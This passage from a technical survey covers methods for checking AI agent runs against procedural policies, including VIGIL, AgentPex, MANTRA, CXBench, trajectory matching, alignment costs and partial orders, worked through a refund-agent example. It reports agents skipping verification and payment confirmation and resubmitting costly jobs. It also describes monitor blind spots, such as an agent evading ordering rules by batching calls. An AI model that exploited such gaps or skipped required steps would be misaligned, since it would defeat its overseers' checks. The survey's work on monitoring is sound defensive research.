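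VIGIL makes this decision with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Each query gives the solver the recorded facts and one expanded rule, and the run breaks the rule exactly when the facts contradict it. The facts already fix every event, so an ordinary loop over the trace could reach the same verdict. But the solver also returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which for run B identifies the premature refund.

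Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs of agents that used skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. Violations occurred in 72 of the runs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the policies for this test from the skills' documentation.

| Checker | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge that read the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
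| Progent, which uses lists of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which checks each call as the agent proposes it | 34 | 12 |

Progent's policies were over-specified on a large scale. They rarely listed every safe command and blocked any they left out, which caused false alarms. VIGIL had the same problem on a smaller scale. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the drafted rule omitted the word "bulk", so it raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. When Li and colleagues removed a structured intermediate step from the drafting, detection fell from 95.8% to 90.3%. Without that step, the model wrote more blanket prohibitions, which missed ordering errors and flagged harmless actions.

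The choice of runs probably favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken obligation and the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded ambiguous cases.

A policy translated faithfully from a document still has the document's gaps. Li and colleagues also monitored 216 runs of skills that companies had already published, and confirmed 34 of the 44 resulting alerts as violations. Some happened because agents ignored a clear rule, and others because of problems in the documents. An NVIDIA workflow set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors, and an agent kept resubmitting them. An example in the documentation for a Cloudflare package broke the package's own rule on handling secrets.

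### AgentPex: rules extracted from prompts and tool schemas

An agent's developers have usually already written many of its rules in the system prompt and in the tool schemas that define each tool's arguments. AgentPex uses a language model to extract these rules and sort them into categories. The table shows examples of what it might extract for the refund agent.

| Category | What it covers | Possible rule |
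|---|---|---|
| Output | What the agent tells the customer | Do not promise a payment date |
| Transition | Order and combination of steps | Verify the customer before paying |
| Forbidden edges | Tool calls that may not follow each other | No refund call straight after another |
| Arguments | Types and limits of tool inputs | Every refund needs an order number |
| Predicted plan | Expected calls for this request | Look up, verify, refund, notify |
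| Predicted final state | Expected data at the end | Order 7731 has one refund of €84 |

For the four general categories, the model is told to extract only rules that the source states explicitly. An airline agent's prompt yielded 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. The predicted plan, by contrast, is inferred by the model from the task. It resembles an example run, and checking against it can penalize an agent for steps that are merely unexpected or for omitting steps that no rule requires, as with the airline agent that did not re-check its cancellations.

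Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and judged the runs, giving each a score from 0 to 100 in every category. Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. But across all of Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 recorded violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. o4-mini skipped required authentication seven times, which is a more serious fault.

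The evidence on AgentPex's own errors is limited. Human reviewers checked 13 alarms about output rules in the telecom runs and found none to be false, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. The sample included only two runs that AgentPex had passed, too few to estimate how many violations it misses. The prompt fully supported nine of ten extracted rules. The tenth omitted the condition under which it applied, which is the same error as VIGIL's missing "bulk" and makes a rule too strict. The rules covered nine of ten passages sampled from the prompts, and the missing one concerned only formatting.

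Sharma and colleagues also tested whether low output scores predicted failed tasks. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence about how well AgentPex detects violations, because a run can break a rule and still complete its task.

### MANTRA: two formal versions of the same manual

Companies often keep their procedures in manuals written for staff. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such manuals into automatic checks for agents. A language model writes the checks. To find its mistakes, *MANTRA* has the model formalise the same passage of the manual a second time, as a world model that specifies what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. An SMT solver then looks for traces on which the checks and the world model disagree.

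The forward search looks for a trace that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model. Such a trace suggests that the checks are under-specified. For each check, the backward audit looks for a trace that the world model allows and that fails only that check. This suggests that the check is over-specified. Either kind of trace could also come from a mistake in the world model, so a language model selects what to repair and the solver runs again.

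In one example, an office must check its inventory before sending a warehouse worker to fetch a monitor. The draft checks required both calls but did not specify their order. The solver produced a trace in which the worker was sent first, and the repair added the missing ordering rule.

MANTRA's `precedes` form requires both calls to occur in the given order, so "V precedes R" (verification before refund) would fail an agent that rightly declined a refund. It would also pass R V R, where the agent refunds, verifies and refunds again, because a verification comes before one of the two refunds. The `after` form avoids both problems because it applies to every refund but does not require one.

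Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 test cases from six manuals of up to 16,644 words. After at most five rounds of repair, 297 passed automatic validation. The researchers read all 297 and removed 12, some of which were over-specified because they required an exact string as an argument. The 406 failures can't be read as an error rate for the checks, since the fault may have been in the world model, but they suggest that a single unvalidated draft is a poor basis for a policy.

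Two versions that agree can still both be wrong, because the same model wrote both and could misread the manual the same way twice, although Anand and colleagues found no such case among the validated ones. The solver also covered only traces of up to 16 calls. Each check refers to the people, products and quantities of one scenario, which suits a benchmark, but to monitor real customers the shop would need to replace these with variables.

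### CXBench: rules that cite their source

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, relied more on people. They extracted 55 obligations by hand from regulations on banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and reduced them to 53 rule cards. Each card cites its source and states when the obligation applies, what the agent must do and what evidence in the trace would show that it did. The card ends with either a deterministic check or a checklist item for a language-model judge.

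One card comes from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. If a customer reports an error by phone and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must explain this during the call and provide the address. CXBench checks that the agent does so before asking the customer to approve the draft of the dispute. The regulation does not mention a draft, so Yu and colleagues had to choose this checkpoint. An insurance rule departs further from its source. It requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority, an order that comes from company workflows, not the cited regulations.

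Seven models each attempted 120 tasks. Of the 840 runs, 582 achieved the right result, but only 116 of those also passed the process checks. A run failed the checks if the judge found even one minor fault, so the faults in the other 466 range from small omissions to serious breaches.

The result also depends heavily on individual rules. By default, the agent prepares a draft and other software submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit directly, the share of its runs that passed both the result and process checks fell from 20.83% to 0.83%. Yu and colleagues then rescored the same runs without the checks specific to direct submission, and 18.33% passed. Most of the drop therefore came from applying a policy that did not match the powers the agent had been given, although about four-fifths of the runs still failed after rescoring.

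### Deterministic rules or a model judge

A deterministic rule always gives the same verdict on the same trace, and people can read and correct it. Anand and colleagues argue that language-model judges are unreliable on strict ordering, preconditions and forbidden actions in long traces. VIGIL's results support this claim. A Claude Opus 4.6 judge missed 24 of the 72 violations, while VIGIL, which used the same model to draft its rules and a solver to do the checking, missed three.

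The advantage almost disappeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. Most of those violations are visible in a single call, so tracking a long history is less necessary.

VIGIL is also less deterministic than its solver because, in the prototype, the language model drafts a policy for each run from that run's actions and values. Two runs of the same skill could therefore be checked against different rules. Li and colleagues suggest storing the policy for reuse, which would also save time, since drafting took 4.05 of the average 4.38 seconds per run. A mistake in a stored rule would affect every run, but it would only have to be fixed once.

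Some rules cannot be formalised. The shop may forbid its agent to pressure customers into accepting store credit, and no list of phrases could cover all the ways of doing that. In CXBench, 466 runs reached a correct result but failed the process check. The deterministic rules alone rejected 38 of them, the rules and the judge both rejected 99, and the judge alone rejected the other 329, which a monitor with only the deterministic rules would have passed.

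Some of those 329 may be false alarms. An expert also assessed 120 runs, and the published rates imply that the judge missed 10 of 93 violations and raised false alarms on 4 of 27 compliant runs. Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower. The expert was a software engineer, and agreement with one engineer does not show that a lawyer would reach the same verdicts under the regulations.

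Sharma and colleagues propose sending each rule to the mechanism that suits it, which is roughly what CXBench does. Some rules need both a program and a judge. If the refund agent must get the customer's agreement before paying, a program can easily check that the agreement came first. A judge has to decide whether "fine, whatever" counts as agreement, and it could record its answer as an event for the program to use.

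## Comparing a run with an example run

The shop can save one good run and compare later runs with it instead of writing rules. An example run is easy to make, but like an executable model, it mixes requirements with incidental features, such as the lookup coming before the verification. The conformance relation therefore has to specify how much a new run may differ from the example.

### From identical runs to shared steps

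Google offers these comparisons in its cloud evaluation service and in the Agent Development Kit (ADK), its library for building agents. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes the comparisons in the service, and ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* describes those in the library. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has a free package called AgentEvals, and LangChain's *Agent Evals* describes its options.

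Let e be the example, w the trace of the new run, and $n_x(w)$ the number of times step x occurs in w.

| Relation | Condition | Google | AgentEvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | $w = e$ | Exact | Strict |
| Example steps in order, extras allowed | Deleting zero or more steps from w leaves e | In-order | – |
| Same steps in any order | $n_x(w) = n_x(e)$ for every x | – | Unordered |
| At least the example steps, in any order | $n_x(w) \ge n_x(e)$ for every x | Any-order | Superset |
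| Only example steps | $n_x(w) \le n_x(e)$ for every x | – | Subset |

Google's any-order match and LangChain's superset mode are the same relation. The relations imply one another as follows:

$$\text{identical} \Rightarrow \text{in order} \Rightarrow \text{at least}, \qquad \text{identical} \Rightarrow \text{same steps} \Rightarrow \text{at least and only}$$

Only the last arrow also holds in reverse, because a run that has at least the example's steps and only those steps has exactly the same steps. A run that passes both the in-order and the only-example tests must be identical to the example, because it contains all the example's steps in order and no others.

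The table leaves out some differences between the products. LangChain's strict mode compares the sequence of messages as well as the tool calls, so an extra message to the customer can make a run fail even when its tool calls match the reference. According to LangChain's documentation, the unordered mode has the same restriction, but a worked example in the package description, LangChain's *AgentEvals*, accepts a run that makes the calls in two messages when the reference makes them in one.

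By default, AgentEvals treats two calls as equal only if they have the same tool and the same arguments, so a saved refund of €84 on order 7731 matches only an identical request. Developers can have the package ignore arguments, compare selected fields or apply their own function. If the shop ignores arguments, it can use one example for every customer, but runs F and G then match that example equally well even though G pays the wrong account.

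### Runs A to E under each relation

The example run in this table is L V R N, and only tool calls count. Only runs A and D follow the shop's policy.

| Relation | A: V L R N | B: L R V N | C: L V R | D: L V S R N | E: L V R R N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In order, extras allowed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same steps in any order | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
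| At least the example steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Only example steps | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail if repeats count |

Every relation misclassifies at least two runs. Exact matching catches all three violations but also flags A and D, which are harmless. In-order matching allows extra steps, so it accepts the search in D but also the second refund in E. Any-order matching also passes B.

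The entry for E in the last row depends on how a tool treats repeated calls. In LangChain's subset mode, a run may include only calls that appear in the reference. A second refund could satisfy this rule because the reference contains an identical call, so developers would do well to test this mode with a repeated call before relying on it.

No combination of these five relations can separate A from B with L V R N as the only example, because A and B have the same result in every row. The shop needs to supply more information, most simply by saving V L R N as a second acceptable run. Exact matching against either example then gets every run right except D, and in-order matching against either gets every run right except E.

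*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, lets a reference include several valid routes in this way. It scores each run against the route that fits best, which is an optimistic measure according to its documentation.

Apple's *TrajectoryExpectation*, part of a 2026 framework for testing apps, lets a developer directly require L and V in either order, then R, then N, and list tools that the agent must never call. Forbidding all additional calls would fail D, while allowing them would pass D and probably E too. This is because the structure has no setting for how often a tool may run, and banning the refund tool would rule out the first refund as well as the second. A partial order, covered in the next section, extends this freedom of order to any set of steps.

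### Tests before release and checks during a run

These tools are mainly for offline testing. ADK's documentation recommends its comparison for regression tests, which check that an update has not changed behaviour on established cases. LangChain suggests running AgentEvals after a change of prompt, tools or model. In both situations the developer chose the request and knows what a good run looks like, but a live customer may ask for something that no saved example covers.

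If a suitable example exists, a monitor can also use some of the relations to raise an alarm during a run. Exact matching fails at the first step that departs from the example. In run B that step is the early refund, so a gate could stop it before any money moved. The same-steps and only-example relations fail as soon as the agent takes a step that is not in the example, or takes a step more times than it appears there. In run E this happens at the second refund.

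In-order and any-order matching can't fail a run before it ends, because the missing steps might still come. They can pass a run early, once every example step has been matched, and nothing the agent does afterwards can reverse that result. A gate that relied on either method would let both improper refunds through.

### Precision, recall and edit distance

Graded measures give a number in place of a pass or fail. Precision is the share of the run's steps that match the example, and recall is the share of the example's steps that the run contains. Google Cloud's definition of precision counts how many of the run's actions also appear in the reference. Read literally, this gives run E full marks, since both refunds appear there. *AuditKIT* instead pairs calls one to one. If M is the largest possible set of pairs,

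$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M|}{|w|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|e|}.$$

The second refund in E then has no partner, and precision falls to 4/5.

The pairing has to be the largest possible because loose argument matching can let one call match several reference calls. Suppose the reference contains a lookup of any order and a lookup of order 7731, and the agent looks up 7731 and then 8040. A program that pairs greedily might match the 7731 call to "any order", leave the 8040 call unmatched, and score a correct run too low.

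Neither precision nor recall takes account of order. Edit distance does, by counting the fewest single-step changes that turn the run into the example. If the only changes are deletions and insertions, a program can build up the distance $d(i,j)$ between the first i steps of the run and the first j steps of the example:

$$d(i,j) = \begin{cases} d(i-1,\,j-1) & \text{if } w_i = e_j \\ 1 + \min\{d(i-1,\,j),\ d(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

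with $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$. The result equals $|w| + |e| - 2\ell$, where ℓ is the length of the longest sequence of steps that occurs in both in the same order. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) turns ℓ into a similarity score by dividing it by the length of the longer sequence.

| Run | Keeps to the policy? | Precision, Google's wording | Precision, one-to-one | Recall | Edit distance | Similarity |
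|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| B | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| C | No | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| E | No | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

No threshold on any of these scores separates A and D from the rest. Under Google's wording, precision falls when a run adds a harmless search but not when it duplicates a payment. Under edit distance, the run with the duplicate payment is closer to the example than a run with a harmless change of order.

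### The cheapest way to reconcile a run with a policy

Edit distance treats A as a deviation because it compares the run with only one example. Process mining, the analysis of event logs from business processes, has techniques that compare a run with a whole model. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists three main groups of these techniques, based on rules, on replaying the log through the model, and on alignments. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art.

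An alignment sets the run beside one of the runs that the model allows and works through both from left to right. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of move. A synchronous move matches a step in the run with the same step in the model. A log move covers a step that only the run has, and a model move covers a step that only the model has. If synchronous moves cost 0 and the others cost 1, the cost of a run is that of its cheapest alignment γ with any allowed run v:

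$$c(w) = \min_{v \in T(P)}\ \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma(w,v)} \text{cost}(\gamma)$$

Here Γ(w, v) is the set of all alignments of w with v. Run A costs nothing, because V L R N is one of the shop's two allowed runs. Run B costs 2, as in this alignment, where ≫ marks a gap:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B | L | R | V | ≫ | N |
| Policy | L | ≫ | V | R | N |
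| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The alignment locates the fault more precisely than a score alone would. It shows that the agent paid a refund before the policy permitted it, and that the refund due after verification never came. But another alignment, which scores the same, has a verification missing before the refund and an extra one after it. A tool that reports only one of these alignments may describe B as either an early refund or a late verification.

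Runs C, D and E each get a penalty of 1, C for a missing notification, D for a search and E for a second refund. The harmless search again gets the same penalty as the second refund.

The breach becomes even harder to see in a longer log. Suppose the agent handles 25 refunds in one session, producing 100 events, and pays one of the customers before verifying them. The total cost is still 2. A common way to turn cost into a fitness score is to divide it by the worst possible cost, which is the cost of matching no events, and subtract the result from 1. The worst possible cost here is 200, so the session scores 0.99.

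Weighting moves differently can help. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025), for example, defines a separate cost for each move. The shop could set the cost of a search to 0 and the cost of a refund that the policy does not permit to 100. That raises the cost of E to 100 but leaves B at 2, because the lowest-cost alignment for B becomes the one with a missing verification. The shop has to set the cost of a skipped verification to 100 as well, which raises the cost of B to 101. With these weights and an alarm on any cost above zero, all five verdicts are right. But to set the weights, the shop has to write down which steps are harmless and which are forbidden, and saving an example was supposed to avoid that work.

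### Skipped confirmations in payment agents

Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied a measure based on process mining to a payment system in which several agents pass work to one another. They recorded each run as the sequence of agents that held control, so the events are handoffs and not tool calls. Their metric, the Agentic Success Rate (ASR), splits the expected and observed sequences into consecutive pairs. The sequence A B C, for instance, contains the pairs AB and BC. If $B_E$ and $B_O$ are the expected and observed collections of pairs, with repeats counted, then

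$$TR = \frac{|B_E \cap B_O|}{|B_E|}, \qquad TP = \frac{|B_E \cap B_O|}{|B_O|}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{2 \cdot TR \cdot TP}{TR + TP}.$$

TR is the recall of handoffs, and TP is their precision. The test had 1,000 requests, split equally among registering a card, retrieving saved cards, paying, and irrelevant questions that the system should reject. Eighteen language models each ran every request five times, for a total of 90,000 runs.

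A payment should pass through a sequence of 11 agents, with 10 handoffs. Partway through, control should return to an agent that obtains the user's explicit confirmation, the only one before the payment. When the user made a direct request, such as "Process my payment", some runs skipped this return and finished with eight handoffs. All eight belonged to the expected sequence, so precision was 100% and recall was 80%, and skipping the confirmation lowered ASR only to 88.9%.

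Ten of the 18 models took this shortcut. Their ASR for payments was 0.01 to 5.45 percentage points below their task success rate. Four of them, including GPT-4.1, had perfect scores for task success and for an older handoff measure that ignores order, so the problem showed only in their ASR.

Huang and colleagues describe the skipping as systematic. This is fair in that every hidden deviation followed the same nine-agent route, but the frequency varied enormously between models. Each model made 1,250 payment runs, and each shortcut lowers a run's score by 11.1 points. GPT-4.1's average of 99.96% therefore corresponds to four or five runs with shortcuts, and Qwen2.5:32b's 99.99% to a single run. The gap of 5.45 points for Qwen2.5:7b implies shortcuts in about half of its payment runs or more, which is nearly all the payments it completed.

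ASR can also miss a wrong order, because it records which handoffs occurred but not their order. Suppose a coordinating agent H receives control back after every step. The sequences H V H R H and H R H V H then contain the same four pairs, HV, VH, HR and RH, so an agent that verified the customer after paying the refund would score 100%. Without a coordinator, ASR is instead too sensitive to order. On the shop's tool calls, with L V R N as the expected sequence, run B scores 0%, the harmless run D scores 57%, and run E, which contains a duplicate refund, scores 86%.

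Huang and colleagues used ASR to decide where to revise prompts and add fixed routing rules, and the success rate of previously struggling models rose by up to 93.8 points. They did not test similar revisions made without ASR, so it is unknown how much the metric contributed to the gain. They propose giving security-critical handoffs more weight in future work.

### Valid routes that the example lacks

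The main objection to all of these comparisons is that they penalize agents for solving a task in a different but equally good way. *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that an agent can often make independent read-only calls in any order, and that settings such as the number of results to fetch can vary without harm. *CIPO* (2026) therefore dropped exact matching and had a language model judge whether each run completed its task, treating the reference as only one possible solution.

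There is reasonable evidence that alternative routes exist, but very little on how often comparisons wrongly reject them. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, found at least one deviation or loop in 663 of 1,294 successful runs (51%). Some of those detours were presumably clumsy rather than valid alternatives, so 51% is not a false-alarm rate.

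Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, come closer to measuring the errors. Experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them (18.5%). In the retail part of τ²-bench, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong, and eight of those failed a good run. They name "trajectory lock-in", where the evaluator accepts only a particular route, as one cause of errors but don't count it separately. Their detailed example of a wrongly failed run has a different cause. The agent made all five expected calls and correctly gave a total of $708, but the benchmark required the text "1628". They are also introducing their own benchmark, so they have an interest in finding fault with the others.

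Wrongly rejecting valid alternatives matters less when the aim is only to rank systems. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on chains of linked facts retrieved from documents, found that valid alternative chains were common but that counting them as errors did not change the ranking. In a monitor, each false alarm matters, because somebody then has to investigate that run or a gate has already stopped it.

One reply to the objection is that leaving the standard path is a warning sign even when the path is not compulsory. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs overlapped more with the standard path, by 0.060 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets. A difference of that size was associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. But in about 40% of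 the 488 comparisons, the successful runs were no closer to the standard path than the failed ones. Overlap is therefore useful for spotting trends over many runs but a poor basis for raising an alarm about a single run.

Another reply is to compare what the agent achieved at each stage rather than which calls it made. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) had an agent solve each task, then used a language model to reduce the successful run to a list of checkpoints. A checkpoint requires either a call to any one of a set of interchangeable tools or a particular value in a tool's result. The list can also include forbidden effects, and it fixes the order of two effects only where one depends on the other. Of 4,651 checkpoints that required a tool call, 15.5% accepted two or more tools (one accepted twelve), whereas exact matching would have accepted only the tool used in the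 example run.

Even this method seems to reject many good runs. Human reviewers checked one model's results on 750 tasks and agreed with 74% of the verdicts overall and about 95% of the passes. Since the model passed roughly half of the tasks, the reviewers must have disputed about half of the failures. These disputes may not all involve alternative routes, but the benchmark's design makes some of them unavoidable. It replays recorded tool results to give every agent the same conditions, so a call that the original run never made returns an error. Kamiński and colleagues also did not measure whether their sets of interchangeable tools are complete.

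The objection is weaker when the route itself is required, as with the payment confirmation. Checking only the result can also reward an agent for doing nothing, as Vaghasiya and colleagues found in τ²-bench. A user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark passed the run because the database was unchanged, as expected, and the scoring did not require a return. A test for at least one call to the return tool would have caught the failure while leaving the agent free to do everything else in any order.

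## Reordered events: partial orders and time windows

Saving V L R N as a second example run stops the false alarm on run A, but this approach doesn't scale. If the agent handles two separate refunds in one session and may switch between them, there are 70 ways to interleave the two sequences of four events. Within each refund, L and V can come in either order, so the shop would have to save 70 × 2 × 2 = 280 examples. One saved run, plus a statement of which events may change places, is much shorter.

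### Swapping independent events

Two events are independent if the reference policy leaves their order free. For a single refund, L and V are independent and every other pair is dependent:

$$\mathit{Ind} = \{(L,V),\ (V,L)\}$$

The independence relation is symmetric, and no event is independent of itself. Two sequences are equivalent if a finite number of swaps of adjacent independent events turns one into the other. Antoni Mazurkiewicz used sets of equivalent sequences in the 1970s to describe programs whose parts run at the same time. These sets are now called Mazurkiewicz traces, which can be confusing because a trace in monitoring is a single recorded sequence.

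Starting from L V R N, the only possible swap exchanges L and V, and the only swap after that leads back again:

$$[\,L\,V\,R\,N\,] = \{\,L\,V\,R\,N,\ \ V\,L\,R\,N\,\}$$

These are exactly the two orders that the shop's policy allows. Run A (V L R N) is in the set. Run B (L R V N) is not, because reaching it would require swapping V and R. Swaps never add or remove an event, so runs C and E also fail. Run D passes only if the abstraction function drops its search.

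A monitor can check whether two sequences are equivalent without trying swaps one by one. For each pair of dependent events, it deletes all other events from both sequences and compares what remains. The sequences are equivalent if the results match for every pair and each event occurs equally often in both. Keeping only V and R reduces the example to V R and run B to R V, so this comparison is enough to reject run B.

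### Partially ordered multisets

Mazurkiewicz's relation applies to the names of events, so if L and R are dependent, every L is dependent on every R. That is too coarse for the session with two refunds, at least if the events carry no order numbers, because each refund has to wait only for its own order's lookup.

A partially ordered multiset, or pomset, attaches the order to individual occurrences. It consists of a set of points, a name for each point, and a partial order ≺ on the points. For a single refund there are four points and three constraints:

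$$L \prec R, \qquad V \prec R, \qquad R \prec N$$

A run fits the pomset if it lists every point once and never puts a point ahead of one that must precede it. Such a list is a linearisation. R needs both L and V before it and N needs R, so only L and V can swap places, and the two linearisations are again L V R N and V L R N. For two refunds, the shop draws the same diagram twice with no constraints between the copies, so six constraints represent all 280 orders.

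Every Mazurkiewicz trace corresponds to a pomset, but Chupilko and Kamkin note that only some pomsets correspond to Mazurkiewicz traces. The difference that causes problems later is that a pomset can leave two events with the same name unordered, whereas a Mazurkiewicz trace always orders them because no event is independent of itself.

### Who declares that tool calls are independent

The mathematics takes the independence relation as given. For an agent somebody has to supply it, and a wrong entry changes which runs pass.

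| Pairs declared independent | Allowed orders | Run A (acceptable) | Run B (violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L V R N | False alarm | Caught |
| L and V | L V R N, V L R N | Passes | Caught |
| L and V, V and R | L V R N, V L R N, L R V N | Passes | Missed |

Declaring another pair of events independent can only enlarge the set of allowed orders, so it may remove false alarms or cause the monitor to miss more violations, but never the reverse.

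In Chupilko and Kamkin's toolkit for checking hardware, the programmer of the reference model declares when one output depends on another. Outputs on different ports, the channels through which a device sends its results, are usually independent unless the programmer declares a dependency. If the shop copied this convention and treated each tool as a port, V and R could occur in either order by default, and one forgotten declaration would let run B through. It is safer for the shop to treat every pair of events as dependent until someone declares otherwise, because an oversight then causes a false alarm, which somebody will probably notice, while a missed violation can go unnoticed for months.

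The usual technical meaning of dependence is also too narrow for policies. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) explains it as the potential of two actions to interfere, for example by writing to the same memory location. Verifying a customer might only read one database, and paying a refund might only write to another. These two calls never interfere, but their order is still the shop's most important rule.

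This matters because many existing methods for finding independent tool calls aim to make agents faster. *ParaAgent* (2026) gives a language model the names, descriptions and required arguments of two tools and asks whether one must finish before the other. A dependency is hard if one tool needs a value or state that only the other can provide, and soft if the tools often appear in a certain order but the later one could be called from the user's request alone. A refund tool needs an order number and an amount, neither of which comes from verification. Unless the refund tool's description mentions verification, a model following these instructions would have little reason to mark V before R as a hard dependency.

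Sometimes the tool's author makes the declaration. *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's command-line coding agent runs tools concurrently if their authors have marked them as read-only. The mark is part of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. It would suit the shop's L and V, which only read. But a tool marked as read-only may still change something, and Anthropic, in the reference for its own agent toolkit, calls such marks optional hints and advises against relying on them for security decisions.

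The agent can also make the declaration, which is the riskiest arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the calls that Claude makes in a single turn are unordered, and the developer's software may run them concurrently or in any order. Strands Agents runs such calls concurrently by default. OpenHands runs them one at a time and warns that concurrent tools that share state can cause race conditions, where the result depends on which call finishes first. So if a model requests V and R in one turn, the same output may produce L V R N in one deployment and L R V N in another. A monitor that treated all calls in a turn as independent would pass both, and the agent could bypass any ordering rule by batching the calls.

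*AgentLTL* gives each call a position in the trace, so even concurrent calls have a definite order. Suppose verification (V) starts at second 0 and ends at second 5, and the refund (R) starts at second 3. A trace sorted by start time shows V before R, even though the refund started without the result of the verification. The shop can avoid this problem by recording the start and end of each call as separate events and requiring V to end before R starts.

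A program can also learn the order from past runs. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) infers a partial order from the logs of successful runs, treating each log as a possibly noisy linearisation. This works well if success means that the agent followed the procedure. If success only means a correct final state, run B counts as a success, and from enough runs like it the program would wrongly infer that V and R are independent. *TraceAegis* (2025) arranges tools in levels and assumes that tools on the same level can change places without altering the outcome, but the shop's procedure can require a particular order even when the outcome doesn't depend on it.

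### Matching events inside time windows

A partial order doesn't specify when an event should happen or how long a monitor should wait for it. Chupilko and Kamkin include time when they compare a system with an executable model. Their monitor tries to pair each event of the run with one from the model.

Let x be an event from the model, with name λ(x) and expected time τ(x), and let y be an event from the run, with name λ(y) and actual time θ(y). The run may be early by at most Δ⁻ or late by at most Δ⁺. Two events can form a pair if they have the same name and the actual time falls inside the window:

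$$\text{match}(x,y) \iff \lambda(x)=\lambda(y)\ \wedge\ \tau(x)-\Delta^-(x)\ \le\ \theta(y)\ \le\ \tau(x)+\Delta^+(x)$$

The run fits the model up to time t if some set $M_t$ of matching pairs, drawn from the events both sides have produced by then, meets four conditions.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Each event belongs to at most one pair | For pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) in $M_t$: $x=x' \Leftrightarrow y=y'$ |
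| No overdue event of the model lacks a partner | $\tau(x)+\Delta^+(x)\le t \Rightarrow \exists y:\ (x,y)\in M_t$ |
| No overdue event of the run lacks a partner | $\theta(y)+\Delta^-(y)\le t \Rightarrow \exists x:\ (x,y)\in M_t$ |
| The run keeps the model's order | For pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) in $M_t$: $x\prec x' \Rightarrow \theta(y)\le\theta(y')$ |

The third condition contains Δ⁻ because an event in the run may come before the model has produced its counterpart. The monitor waits Δ⁻ for that counterpart before it treats the event as unexpected. A system conforms to the model if a suitable $M_t$ exists at every moment and for every sequence of inputs, so a single run can disprove conformance but not prove it.

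Chupilko and Kamkin illustrate the definition with four events. The windows are [0, 2] for a, [1, 3] for b, [0, 4] for c and [1, 5] for d, and both a and b must come before c and d. The run produces b at 1, a at 2 and c at 3. All three events fall inside their windows, and their order is allowed because a and b can come in either order and c follows both. At time 4 the windows of a, b and c have closed, and each event has a partner. The verdict is still undecided because d can occur until time 5. If it hasn't occurred by then, the second condition fails and the run violates the reference.

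The windows and the partial order are separate constraints. If c had come at 1.5 instead of 3, it would still have been inside its own window, but it would have come before a, and the fourth condition would have failed.

### How the live monitor works

The definition only requires a suitable set of pairs to exist. To find one during the run, Chupilko and Kamkin's monitor keeps two waiting sets, one for unpaired events of the model and one for unpaired events of the run.

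When the run produces an event, the monitor searches the model's waiting events for a match. To enforce the partial order, it searches only events whose predecessors have all left the waiting set. A match must have the right name and a suitable time window, and if several events qualify, the monitor picks the one with the earliest expected time. It then removes both events from the waiting sets and never revisits the pair. When the model produces an event, the monitor searches the run's waiting events in much the same way and picks the earliest suitable one. Any event without a match stays in its waiting set.

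If a model event x is still waiting at its deadline, τ(x) + Δ⁺(x), the monitor reports a missing output. If a run event y is still waiting at its deadline, θ(y) + Δ⁻(y), the monitor reports an unexpected output. Either report ends the monitoring with a violating verdict.

The next table shows each step of the example, assuming the model emits each event in the middle of its window: a at 1, b and c at 2, and d at 3.

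| Time | Model emits | Run emits | Pairs made | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
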